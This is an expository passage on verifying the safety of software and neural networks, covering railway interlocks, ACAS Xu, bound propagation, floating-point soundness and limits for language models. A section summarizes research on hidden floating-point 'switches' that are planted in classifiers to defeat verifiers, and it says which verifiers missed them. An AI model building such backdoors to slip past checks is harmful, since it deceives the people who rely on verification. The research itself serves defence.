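The earlier miles still count as evidence, but only if there is an argument that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this is hard to argue for a safety-critical system. A fix may introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse that fault could be than the one removed. The obvious way to gain confidence is another long run without failures.

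For an interlock, an engineer can sometimes avoid that run by using the cone of influence to show that a change to one part of the program cannot affect the logic for a particular set of points. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights at once, so she has no unchanged part to exclude. Replaying old recordings through the new network may catch some regressions, but the other drivers in a recording can't react if the car now brakes earlier.

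Developers can't freeze the software either. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes roads and similar settings as *open worlds*, in which a system will meet new things even where it is meant to operate. When a new kind of vehicle appears, developers have to collect pictures of it, retrain the perception system and perhaps change how the car plans its path. The National Academies call this continuous improvement a requirement. The updates needed to keep a learned system safe therefore also weaken the statistical evidence for its safety.

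A change in the surroundings can do the same without any update. The National Academies describe a network that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. It could pass any number of tests in which the bears stand in snow and still fail when there is no snow. Training also tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. If a rare case becomes common, as when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts a medical imaging system, the error rate rises. Earlier hours or miles of testing support a claim about the new conditions only if someone can show that the difference doesn't matter.

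### Choosing tests by structure

Testers can also choose their tests deliberately. *Coverage criteria* set a minimum for how thoroughly tests must exercise the program. One strict criterion, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Suppose points may move if the signaller requests it and either the track is clear or a bypass is on. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

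| Request | Clear | Bypass | Points may move? | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Starting case |
| No | Yes | No | No | The request matters |
| Yes | No | No | No | The clear track matters |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The bypass matters |

The number of tests can grow roughly in proportion to the number of conditions, instead of doubling with each added condition. But the tester assumes that the faults lie in conditions the program contains. If the programmer forgot to check a second track section, the tests can meet the criterion without ever involving that section. The criterion is nearly useless for a neural network, whose code is mostly multiplication and addition with few decisions. A handful of pictures may cover all of that code while testing almost nothing of what the network learned.

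A *complete test suite* gives a stronger guarantee. It accepts every correct implementation and catches every incorrect one within a stated *fault domain*, the set of implementations the tester is willing to consider. Peleska, Huang and Hübner (2016), in *A Novel Approach to HW/SW Integration Testing of Route-Based Interlocking System Controllers*, built such suites for the controllers that lock and release railway routes. They started from a design model that other tools can prove safe, and tested whether the implementation behaves as the model does.

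Their method has four steps:

1. Group inputs that have the same effect on the model in every state, so that one input can represent its whole group.
2. Find input sequences that bring the model into each of its states.
3. From each state, apply an input from every group and compare the output with the model's.
4. Apply further inputs chosen to reveal which state the controller is now in, since it may have given the right output and still moved to the wrong state.

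One version of this method needed 670 tests for a route on a small example network and 2,291 for a route at Lyngby station in Denmark. Peleska and colleagues then planted small errors in working implementations and counted how many the tests caught. Their preferred strategy picked inputs at random within each group, half of them from the group's boundary.

| Implementation | Faulty versions | Caught by the preferred strategy | Caught by the same number of purely random tests |
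|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, direct coding | 277 | 98.0% | 49.3% |
| Small network, generic coding | 246 | 99.5% | 40.1% |
| Lyngby | 269 | 98.4% | 17.2% |

At Lyngby, raising the number of random tests from 4,923 to 188,170 increased the share caught only from 17.4% to 18.2%. A route controller reaches its later states only after the right series of inputs, which random choices seldom produce.

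The preferred strategy missed a few faulty versions because the planted errors could fall outside the fault domain. The guarantee holds only if the real controller has no more states than the tester allows for and groups its inputs as the model does. Peleska and colleagues concede that this is very hard to prove. A hidden counter that causes a fault on the thousandth train, for example, would add many states. With 20 groups of inputs, allowing for even five more states multiplies the number of tests by about 3.2 million. The experiment also planted errors only in software, so it may have missed faults typical of hardware.

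This kind of testing fits interlocks well because it checks whether the running controller matches the proved model, which is one of the things a proof leaves open. The camera network has no such model, so its tester can't group pictures in this way.

### Simulating rare events

If danger is concentrated in a few rare situations, a simulator can produce them far more often than they occur in real life. Suppose low sun shines straight into the camera during one train passage in 1,000. A tester simulates 4,605 such passages, and the network detects every train. By the formula, its error rate in low sun is at most one in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Since low sun affects one passage in 1,000, it causes at most one error per million passages. Ordinary testing would need about 4.6 million passages to support the same limit.

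The method relies on assumptions about the simulator and the railway in place of those missing passages. Low sun must be as rare as assumed, simulated glare must affect the network as real glare does, and the tester must have thought to test for low sun. Snow on the lens needs a separate simulation. The National Academies list the mismatch between simulated and real data as one of the causes of errors after deployment.

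Simulators can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system takes one input a day and each input can be tested in a tenth of a second, testing could demonstrate their 10⁻⁹ target in about 1.3 years. A flight control system takes at least ten inputs per second, so testing it at the same speed would again take over a million years.

Computers have become much faster and cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that very long simulated tests had become feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the test equipment and the *oracle*, which decides whether an output is correct. Even a billion simulated hours give little evidence that a program is correct if the oracle was built on the same misunderstanding as the program.

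### Betting on a perfect program

A short program may have no faults, in which case it will never fail because of its design, however long it runs. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* describes a Bayesian method that uses this possibility. The assessor gives only partial beliefs, including the probability that the program is perfect, and doesn't have to state a probability for every failure rate. The calculation then has to give a result that is guaranteed to be conservative.

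A simple version shows how much this can save. Let *p* be the assessor's probability that the program is perfect, and assume nothing about its failure rate λ if it isn't. After *T* failure-free hours, the probability of a failure in the next hour is at most the largest value, over all λ, of

```
λ (1 − p) e^(−λT) / (p + (1 − p) e^(−λT))
```

The numerator is approximately the probability that the program is imperfect, has survived the test and fails in the next hour. Dividing by the probability of surviving the test accounts for the clean result. The worst case is a program that fails about once in *T* hours. One that fails much more often would probably have failed during the test, and one that fails much less often is less likely to fail in the next hour.

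If *p* is 90%, the bound is about 0.039/*T*, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes 39 million hours, compared with a billion for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with almost no prior knowledge. If *p* is 99%, it takes 3.7 million hours, or about 420 years on one unit. If *p* is 99.9%, it takes about 370,000 hours, which 100 units could complete in five months.

A 99.9% belief that the program is perfect has replaced the missing hours of testing, and that is a strong belief. A proof is one of the few things that could justify it for an interlock program, provided that the specification and the trusted base are also very unlikely to be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. An assessor would need such figures to choose *p*.

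The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, so *p* is zero for the camera network. With *p* at zero, the calculation gives no useful limit, however long the test.

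## What can be proved about a trained network

Testing can't establish how safe the camera network is, but a proof about its weights can cover far more images than any test rig could supply.

In the *network verification problem*, a verifier is given a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a property that the output should have. It must either show that *f*(*x*) has the property for every *x* in *X* or find an input in *X* for which the property fails. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that tools search for a counterexample, as they do for interlocks.

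### Properties that engineers can write down

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. For a picture that the network labels correctly, *X* contains every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε, and the network must give all of them the same label.

Suppose our camera takes greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and ε is one level. Each pixel can stay as it is or move one level up or down, so *X* contains about 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, or 10⁴⁷⁷¹. A proof covers all of them, which testing could not do. But a person couldn't tell these pictures apart. If the train moves one pixel to the left, the picture falls outside *X*, because the pixels along the train's edge change by much more than one level.

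Other properties have exact definitions too. Bollig gives the examples of fairness and equivalence below.

| Property | What must hold for every input in *X* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | The output stays within stated limits | A brake command stays between 0 and 1 |
| Monotonicity | Raising one input never lowers the output | A predicted stopping distance never falls as speed rises |
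| Fairness | Changing only a sensitive input never changes the answer | A loan decision doesn't depend on gender |
| Equivalence | Two networks give the same answer | A small network can replace a large one |
| Advisory rule | A stated situation rules out a stated answer | An aircraft on a collision course never gets "clear of conflict" |

Monotonicity, fairness and equivalence are properties that compare two outputs, so the tool joins two networks (or two copies of one) into a single larger network and verifies the result. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this method on image classifiers. They look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that seems to produce a certain behaviour, and prove that its output stays close to the whole network's output throughout a region around chosen images. Circuits that researchers had checked only on sample images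 could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the input. The joined network is harder to verify because it has up to twice as many neurons.

### Proving that the larger of two numbers is at most 1

The readable network in Bollig's notes returns the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*. It has three ReLU neurons:

```
a = ReLU(x − y)
b = ReLU(y)
c = ReLU(−y)
output = a + b − c
```

Let *X* be all pairs of inputs between 0 and 1, and let the property be that the output is at most 1. A person who knows what the network computes can see that this is true, but the verifier has only the weights to work from.

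The method that needs the least computation is *interval arithmetic*, which works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron in turn. The difference *x* − *y* lies between −1 and 1, so *a* lies between 0 and 1. So does *b*. Since −*y* is never positive, *c* is 0. Adding these up puts the output between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic does not track that *a* and *b* depend on the same *y*. The output could reach 2 only if *a* and *b* were both 1, but *a* = 1 requires *y* = 0 and *b* = 1 requires *y* = 1.

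A better method keeps the expressions. On these inputs *b* is always *y* and *c* is always 0, so *a* is the only neuron whose behaviour is undecided. The tool splits the problem on the sign of *x* − *y*:

- If *x* ≥ *y*, then *a* = *x* − *y*. The output is (*x* − *y*) + *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* < *y*, then *a* = 0. The output is *y*, which is at most 1.

This proves the property. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because in the first case interval arithmetic would still allow both *a* and *b* to be 1.

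With *k* undecided neurons there may be 2ᵏ cases, so state explosion returns. Sixty-four undecided neurons can produce as many cases as the 64 doors did. Some of these cases may be impossible. Bollig's other network, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, has two undecided neurons on the same inputs, which gives four cases to consider. One of them is impossible because *y* would have to be both greater than *x* and less than a tenth of *x*, with both inputs between 0 and 1.

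Working through the other three cases by hand shows that, for inputs between 0 and 1, this network's output is between 0.06 and 0.15 above the true maximum. This is a full proof about a network that nobody can understand by reading its weights. It doesn't rule out the network's error for the inputs 100 and 0, because 100 is outside that range.

The same calculation shows that the network is not monotone, although the maximum function is. If *x* is 1 and *y* rises from 0 to 0.08, the true maximum stays at 1 but the network's output falls from 1.148 to 1.072. Nothing in the three sample outputs in Bollig's notes suggests this.

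### Straight lines and branches

Real networks have too many undecided neurons to split on all of them, so tools first try to get a good bound without splitting. *Bound propagation* carries bounds through the network layer by layer. Interval arithmetic is the simplest version. CROWN, a tighter version, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and follows the resulting expressions back to the inputs.

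In the example, the input to neuron *a* is *x* − *y*, which lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, the line (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 is never below the ReLU. The output is therefore at most (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 + *y*, which simplifies to (*x* + *y* + 1)/2 and can't exceed 1.5. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 2 but still doesn't prove the property.

A refinement called α-CROWN tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines. It wouldn't help here, because the bound of 1.5 comes from an upper line, whose slope is fixed. All these methods are sound but incomplete.

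Interval bounds get looser with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on networks that recognize handwritten digits, with each pixel free to vary by up to 0.02. They used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds so that they could split the work between two processors. This made almost no difference on a network with two layers of 256 neurons, but the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. The bounds were still sound, but bounds hundreds of units too loose will rarely prove anything useful.

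*Branch and bound* combines bound propagation with splitting. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* with a small network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and must output at least −2.5. The tool computes a margin for each problem. A positive margin proves the property, and a negative one means there might be a violation.

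1. For the whole problem the margin is −2.1. The tool runs the network on the suspected counterexample and finds a false positive.
2. The tool splits on the sign of one neuron's input. The two halves have margins of −1.8 and −2, and both suspected counterexamples are again false.
3. It splits both halves. Two of the four parts get a margin of 0.4, which proves the property there. Another has a margin of −0.3 and another false positive. The last has a margin of −1.4 and a real counterexample, so the property is false and the search ends.

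Zhang and colleagues' tool first checks the parts that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 problems with digit and photograph classifiers, it was up to 80 times faster than existing methods. It helped most when the property was false, which makes sense because one counterexample ends the search, while a proof requires checking every part regardless of order.

A tool can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. In the example of the maximum, it would cut the square of inputs into smaller squares. The square in the corner where *x* and *y* are both 1 always contains points on both sides of the line *x* = *y*, so neuron *a* stays undecided there. Each time the tool halves that square's sides, the straight-line bound improves, from 1.5 to 1.25 and then to 1.125, but it never reaches 1. Three halvings would prove that the output is at most 1.1. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note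 that splitting the inputs suits control networks, which have only a few inputs, compared with thousands for a picture.

### Reluplex and the aircraft advisories

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers then trained a prototype set of 45 networks to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

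These inputs are physical quantities, so engineers could write requirements for the networks by hand, which they can't do for pixels. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten such requirements with an exact solver of the same name. The solver treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. It first solves the linear equations while ignoring the link between each input and its output, then repairs any pair that breaks the ReLU rule. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing, because splitting all 300 neurons could in principle give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

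One property was that "clear of conflict" must not get the best score when the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards one's own. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks checked. It also found a counterexample to a rule about when a network may change an earlier "weak left" advisory, and it timed out on some other checks.

The formal version of the head-on property is much narrower than its description in words. It covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, an almost exactly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one aircraft and 960 for the other. At those speeds, the two aircraft would cross that range of distances in less than a sixth of a second. The proof doesn't cover a head-on approach when the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart, where a turn would be more useful. An engineer would need further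 proofs for those longer distances, and a separate argument that good advice keeps the aircraft apart.

### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. It doesn't require examining the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if one answer wins by a large enough margin, no small change to the original picture can alter the result of the vote.

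Suppose pixels range from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The camera network answers "occupied" on all 1,000 noisy copies of one picture. By the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, the true share of "occupied" answers is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence. The theorem then guarantees the answer for any change to the picture with a length below

```
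0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.993) ≈ 1.23
```

Here 99.3% of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(0.993) standard deviations above its average. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In our 100 by 100 picture, a length of 1.23 allows every pixel to change by about 0.012, or three brightness levels out of 256. Using a hundred times as many copies would raise the guaranteed length only to about 1.9.

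The certificate is probabilistic, so at 99.9% confidence, someone who certifies 1,000 pictures should allow for about one wrong certificate. The certificate also applies to the vote, not to the network alone, so the railway would have to run the vote every time it used the camera. With 1,000 copies per picture, that could be too slow for a moving train.

In return, the method works for any network that is quick enough to run many times. Cohen and colleagues applied it to a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On 49% of test pictures, the classifier was right and had a certificate against every change shorter than 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a picture, moves each value by about a third of one brightness level.

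### How hard the problem is in theory

A complete verifier can exist for ReLU networks and properties made of linear inequalities. Each ReLU has two cases, and each case gives linear equations that a computer can solve. Bollig uses this to show that this verification problem is decidable, meaning some algorithm always eventually gives the right answer.

It may take a very long time. Finding a counterexample is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every network. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the condition "A or B or C", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

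```
1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
```

is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. A network can contain one such expression for each condition in a puzzle, with 1 − *a* in place of *a* for "not A", and add up the results. If the puzzle has 50 conditions, the output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. Inputs such as 0.7 would spoil this, so the network also computes ReLU(*a* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *a*) − 0.5 for each input. This is zero only when *a* is exactly 0 or 1, and the property demands that it be zero.

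A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, including the formulas that interlock verifiers pass to SAT solvers. Training does not guarantee that a network's weights have the simple structure that keeps interlock formulas manageable.

Without ReLUs or other nonlinear functions, the problem is easy, but such a network can compute only a linear function. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, raise a different difficulty. Bollig describes a proof that deciding all properties of networks with a certain mix of functions, including the sigmoid, is equivalent to an unsolved problem about exponentials posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tools can still prove many individual properties of such networks by enclosing the curves between straight lines.

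Recurrent networks are harder to verify. They read a sequence one item at a time and feed their internal state back into the next step. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some sequence, of any length, gets a score of at least one half. Verifiers can avoid this problem by limiting the sequence length. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, describe a method by Choi and colleagues (2025) that makes one copy of the recurrent layer for each time step and verifies the result as an ordinary network. Like bounded model checking, this proves nothing about sequences longer than the limit.

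### An incompleteness argument from 2026

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that safety verification has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list of results.

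Hasan represents one use of an AI system as a string *x*, which contains the input, the output and the policy the output should follow. Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system, no statement of the form "*x* complies with the policy, and the complexity of *x* is greater than *n*" has a proof once *n* is large enough.

The theorem is correct, and it follows a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose there were a proof that some *x* has no description shorter than *n* bits, with *n* equal to one million. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form and print its *x*. The program needs a fixed amount of text plus the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. For large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits. It is also a description of *x*, so what was proved is false.

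A verifier can prove compliance with any policy that a computer can check by a calculation that always finishes, however complex the case is. Suppose the input is a million coin tosses and the policy requires the output to equal the first toss. The verifier only has to compare two bits, however complex the other tosses are. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. The difficulty lies in proving how complex a case is, which a safety engineer has no reason to do.

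Some policies are not of that kind, such as "the program in this output never deletes a file, however long it runs". Every sound verifier will fail to prove some true cases of such a policy, but that already follows from Rice's theorem, without any argument about complexity.

Hasan's proposed remedy is to attach a proof to each output, as in proof-carrying code. But a fixed checker has to accept those proofs, so the supposed limit, if it existed, would apply to them too. The theorem also concerns only one input and one output at a time, so it does not address whether a verifier can prove something about a network over a whole region of inputs. Bollig's decidability result shows that this is possible for ReLU networks with linear properties.

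### Competitions and the size of networks

Researchers compare their verification tools at VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. All the tools read networks and properties in the same two file formats and ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final problems, which made it harder to tune a tool to those problems.

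*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next contest, in Lisbon, which again compared how fast the tools were and how well they scaled. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name α,β-CROWN as the winner of every contest from 2021 to 2024. This tool combines adjustable straight-line bounds with branch and bound, and handles thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. A win shows that a tool did best on the chosen problems, which may not resemble the ones a railway or an aircraft maker needs to solve.

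Claims about the largest verified network also need to state the property and the input region, because the number of weights means little without them. In one test, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds on the output of a network with a layer of about 1.07 billion weights, allowing each input to vary by 0.01. Splitting the work between two processors cut the peak memory on each from about 27 gigabytes to 13.5. The test measured memory use on a network with a single hidden layer, and they did not use the bounds to prove any safety requirement.

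The same researchers also completed a proof for ResNet-large, a 2024 contest network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The contest's problems for this network are about local robustness, so a proof covers one test picture and very small changes to it, but not a different photograph of the same object.

Adding processors may not be enough to verify much larger networks. During branch and bound, the tool used most of its memory to store the adjustable slopes for each neuron, not the weights. In their review of 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, Newcomb and Ochoa list scaling to large and complex models and a lack of real-world validation among the field's persistent problems.

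In these results, engineers could prove that controllers with a few inputs and a few hundred neurons met requirements that matter in operation, but they could not do so for anything like the camera network.

### Large language models

Language models are *transformers*, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. In April 2026, Bollig knew of only a few works on verifying transformers, and the two he cites study robustness. Newcomb and Ochoa included language models in their search terms but list them as a subject for future research. Neither source describes a proof that a large language model obeys a rule, such as never explaining how to make a pathogen, for every prompt.

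No algorithm can settle every question about every transformer, because a transformer in its most general form can carry out any computation that a computer can. Bollig regards it as an open problem to find restricted kinds of transformer for which interesting properties are decidable.

A real model with a limit on prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, but too many to test individually. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 items. Bound propagation would have to check regions of numbers instead, and useful regions are hard to choose because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed slightly. Verifiers can vary the numbers that represent a word, but a small region around those numbers may contain no other word.

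Random word choice also limits what can be proved about a language model. The model's last step normally turns scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which in exact arithmetic gives every item in the vocabulary a probability above zero. If the system picks at random from the whole vocabulary, every possible sentence has some chance of appearing. The claim that the model never writes a certain sentence is then false, so no verifier could prove it. An engineer could try to prove that the probability is below some limit, or make the system always pick the most likely item. She would still need a formal definition of a harmful answer, which is harder to write than a definition of a train in pixels.

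## What a proof about a network leaves unproved

Engineers could write exact requirements for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. For a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, they would first have to define, in terms of pixels, which images show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to do this, because a pedestrian may be standing, lying down or half hidden by a van, and at night may be only a few dark pixels.

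### No definition of a pedestrian

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the lack of a specification as one reason trained components are unlikely to become as reliable as the best conventional software. As Bollig argues, engineers who could write a complete specification would probably not need the network.

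There is an exception when the definition exists but needs too much memory or time, as with the table of advice that the ACAS Xu networks replaced.

Requirements for whole systems can hide the missing definition. Bensalem and colleagues describe a requirement for an unmanned aircraft that refers to the distance to an intruder, as if the perception system always measured that distance correctly. Another specification language has a term for "x is a pedestrian", which refers to what x really is.

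Most proofs about image networks use local robustness instead, which requires only that the network's answer stay the same for images close to a known one. A wrong answer can meet this requirement. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may make the same mistake on every nearby image, and a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is robust by definition. Researchers can exclude such cases by counting only images that the network labels correctly, but then a person has to supply the right answer for each image.

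A proof of robustness around known images also covers few new ones. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports that the verified regions were too tight to include images from the test set. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this use of data as a specification "extremely overfitted". Both papers favour a wider specification based on *neural activation patterns*, which record the neurons that are typically on or off for examples of one class. The verifier then tries to prove that every input with the pattern gets that class's label. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the patterns in the 2022 paper covered 84% of the data.

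However, these patterns come from the network itself. If a network has learned to recognise bears by the snow behind them, a dog in the snow may produce the "bear" pattern too, and the proof would still succeed.

Training a network to make its robustness easier to prove can also reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, cites research in which the reduction was drastic.

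### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even when engineers have a property and a proof, the proof usually treats the network as a calculation with real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Computers normally run networks with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and the order of operations can change the result:

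```
(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1
```

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, a function that networks commonly use in place of the sigmoid because it takes less computation. SoftSign divides *x* by |*x*| + 1, and with real numbers its value never falls as *x* rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.00000286. Similarly, a network proved over the real numbers never to predict a shorter stopping distance at a higher speed could still do so in 32-bit arithmetic, although an error this small would rarely matter by itself.

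Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for cases in which rounding changes a network's answer. They trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be complete. Their search had three steps:

1. Adjust the brightness of a picture until MIPVerify can only just prove local robustness. Dimming it by another ten-millionth makes the proof fail.
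2. Within the region that the proof covers, find the picture for which the network comes closest to changing its answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to that picture, of up to 0.0000002 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, until the running network gets it wrong.

Researchers found misclassified images in regions where MIPVerify had found none. They had to search separately for each implementation of the network because each rounded numbers differently.

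These pictures lie at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. An engineer could exclude them by requiring the correct label's score to exceed every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc adjustments are not enough, so the engineer would need a sound upper bound on that error.

A small margin gives no protection against a network built to exploit rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a switch in a digit classifier. The switch was a neuron that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another was accurate only in 32-bit arithmetic.

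Szász and colleagues also built three networks with switches that depend on the order of additions. In the hardest one to detect, a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if the large number comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0. They ran these networks in eight environments with different software libraries, processor types and numbers of pictures processed at once. They then checked all the networks with eight verifiers in ten set-ups.

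| Switch depends on | Environments in which it caused wrong answers | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easiest switch, accuracy with one library on a graphics processor was 0.11% when pictures were processed one at a time and 98.11% when they were processed ten at a time.

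Szász and colleagues planted these switches deliberately, so their results aren't evidence that ordinary training produces them. The danger is greatest when a buyer relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. Jia and Rinard also consider this situation.

Making the verifier's arithmetic more exact would not help, because the vehicle would still run a different calculation. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation can be sound for the running network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as that network. This requires a computer that always performs the additions in the same order. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can limit the rounding error to a known amount.

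Another option is to verify the network's program code with tools that model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of network code with known correct verdicts. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the examples and wrong on 3%, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For complete networks, using a computer with a fixed order of operations and a verifier that follows the same order looks more promising for now.

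### Whole encounters

A proof about single answers also doesn't cover what happens after each one. ACAS Xu gives new advice every second, the aircraft turns, and the turn changes the next input, so the network and the aircraft form a *closed loop*. Reluplex proved that the networks don't report "clear of conflict" in certain head-on situations, but this doesn't show that the two aircraft will stay apart.

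Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that whole encounters end safely. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. An encounter was unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran worked backwards from these near-collisions:

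1. Divide all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier situations to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep those for which the advice leads to the near-collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier situations remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

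If the search had run out of earlier situations for every group, it would have shown that the system with rounded inputs was safe. Instead, it usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks and no rounding, and the encounters were still unsafe.

In one encounter, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but couldn't get away in time. In another, an aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder coming from behind when the system turned it back into the intruder's path, causing a near-collision.

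A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, and its numerical bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. At the same time, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the change. A proof about one advisory at a time could easily miss this fault, because the advice on each side of the jump might look reasonable.

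To see whether ordinary testing would have found such cases, Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 was unsafe. In another 100 batches, the aircraft started at different altitudes and lost their vertical separation over time, and about one encounter in 21 million was unsafe. The system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in the unsafe simulations, but the backward search found an unsafe case at 964 feet per second. The simulations showed that the system was unsafe, but they would have misled anyone who used them to choose a safe speed range.

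Bak and Tran proved ACAS Xu safe for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version that rounds its inputs to a grid. The proof took about 32 minutes. The rounded version behaves like a large lookup table, so engineers can check it by running its neural networks, however large they are. The networks had compressed ACAS Xu's original table by a factor of 1,000.

The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second could cross the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to the time in between.

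### Inputs outside the proof

Bak and Tran gave the networks the true positions of both aircraft. In service, those positions come from sensors, whose readings may be wrong or fall outside the set *X* of inputs that a proof covers.

Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error rate in a way that separates the network from its surroundings:

```
error rate = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × e(x)
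```

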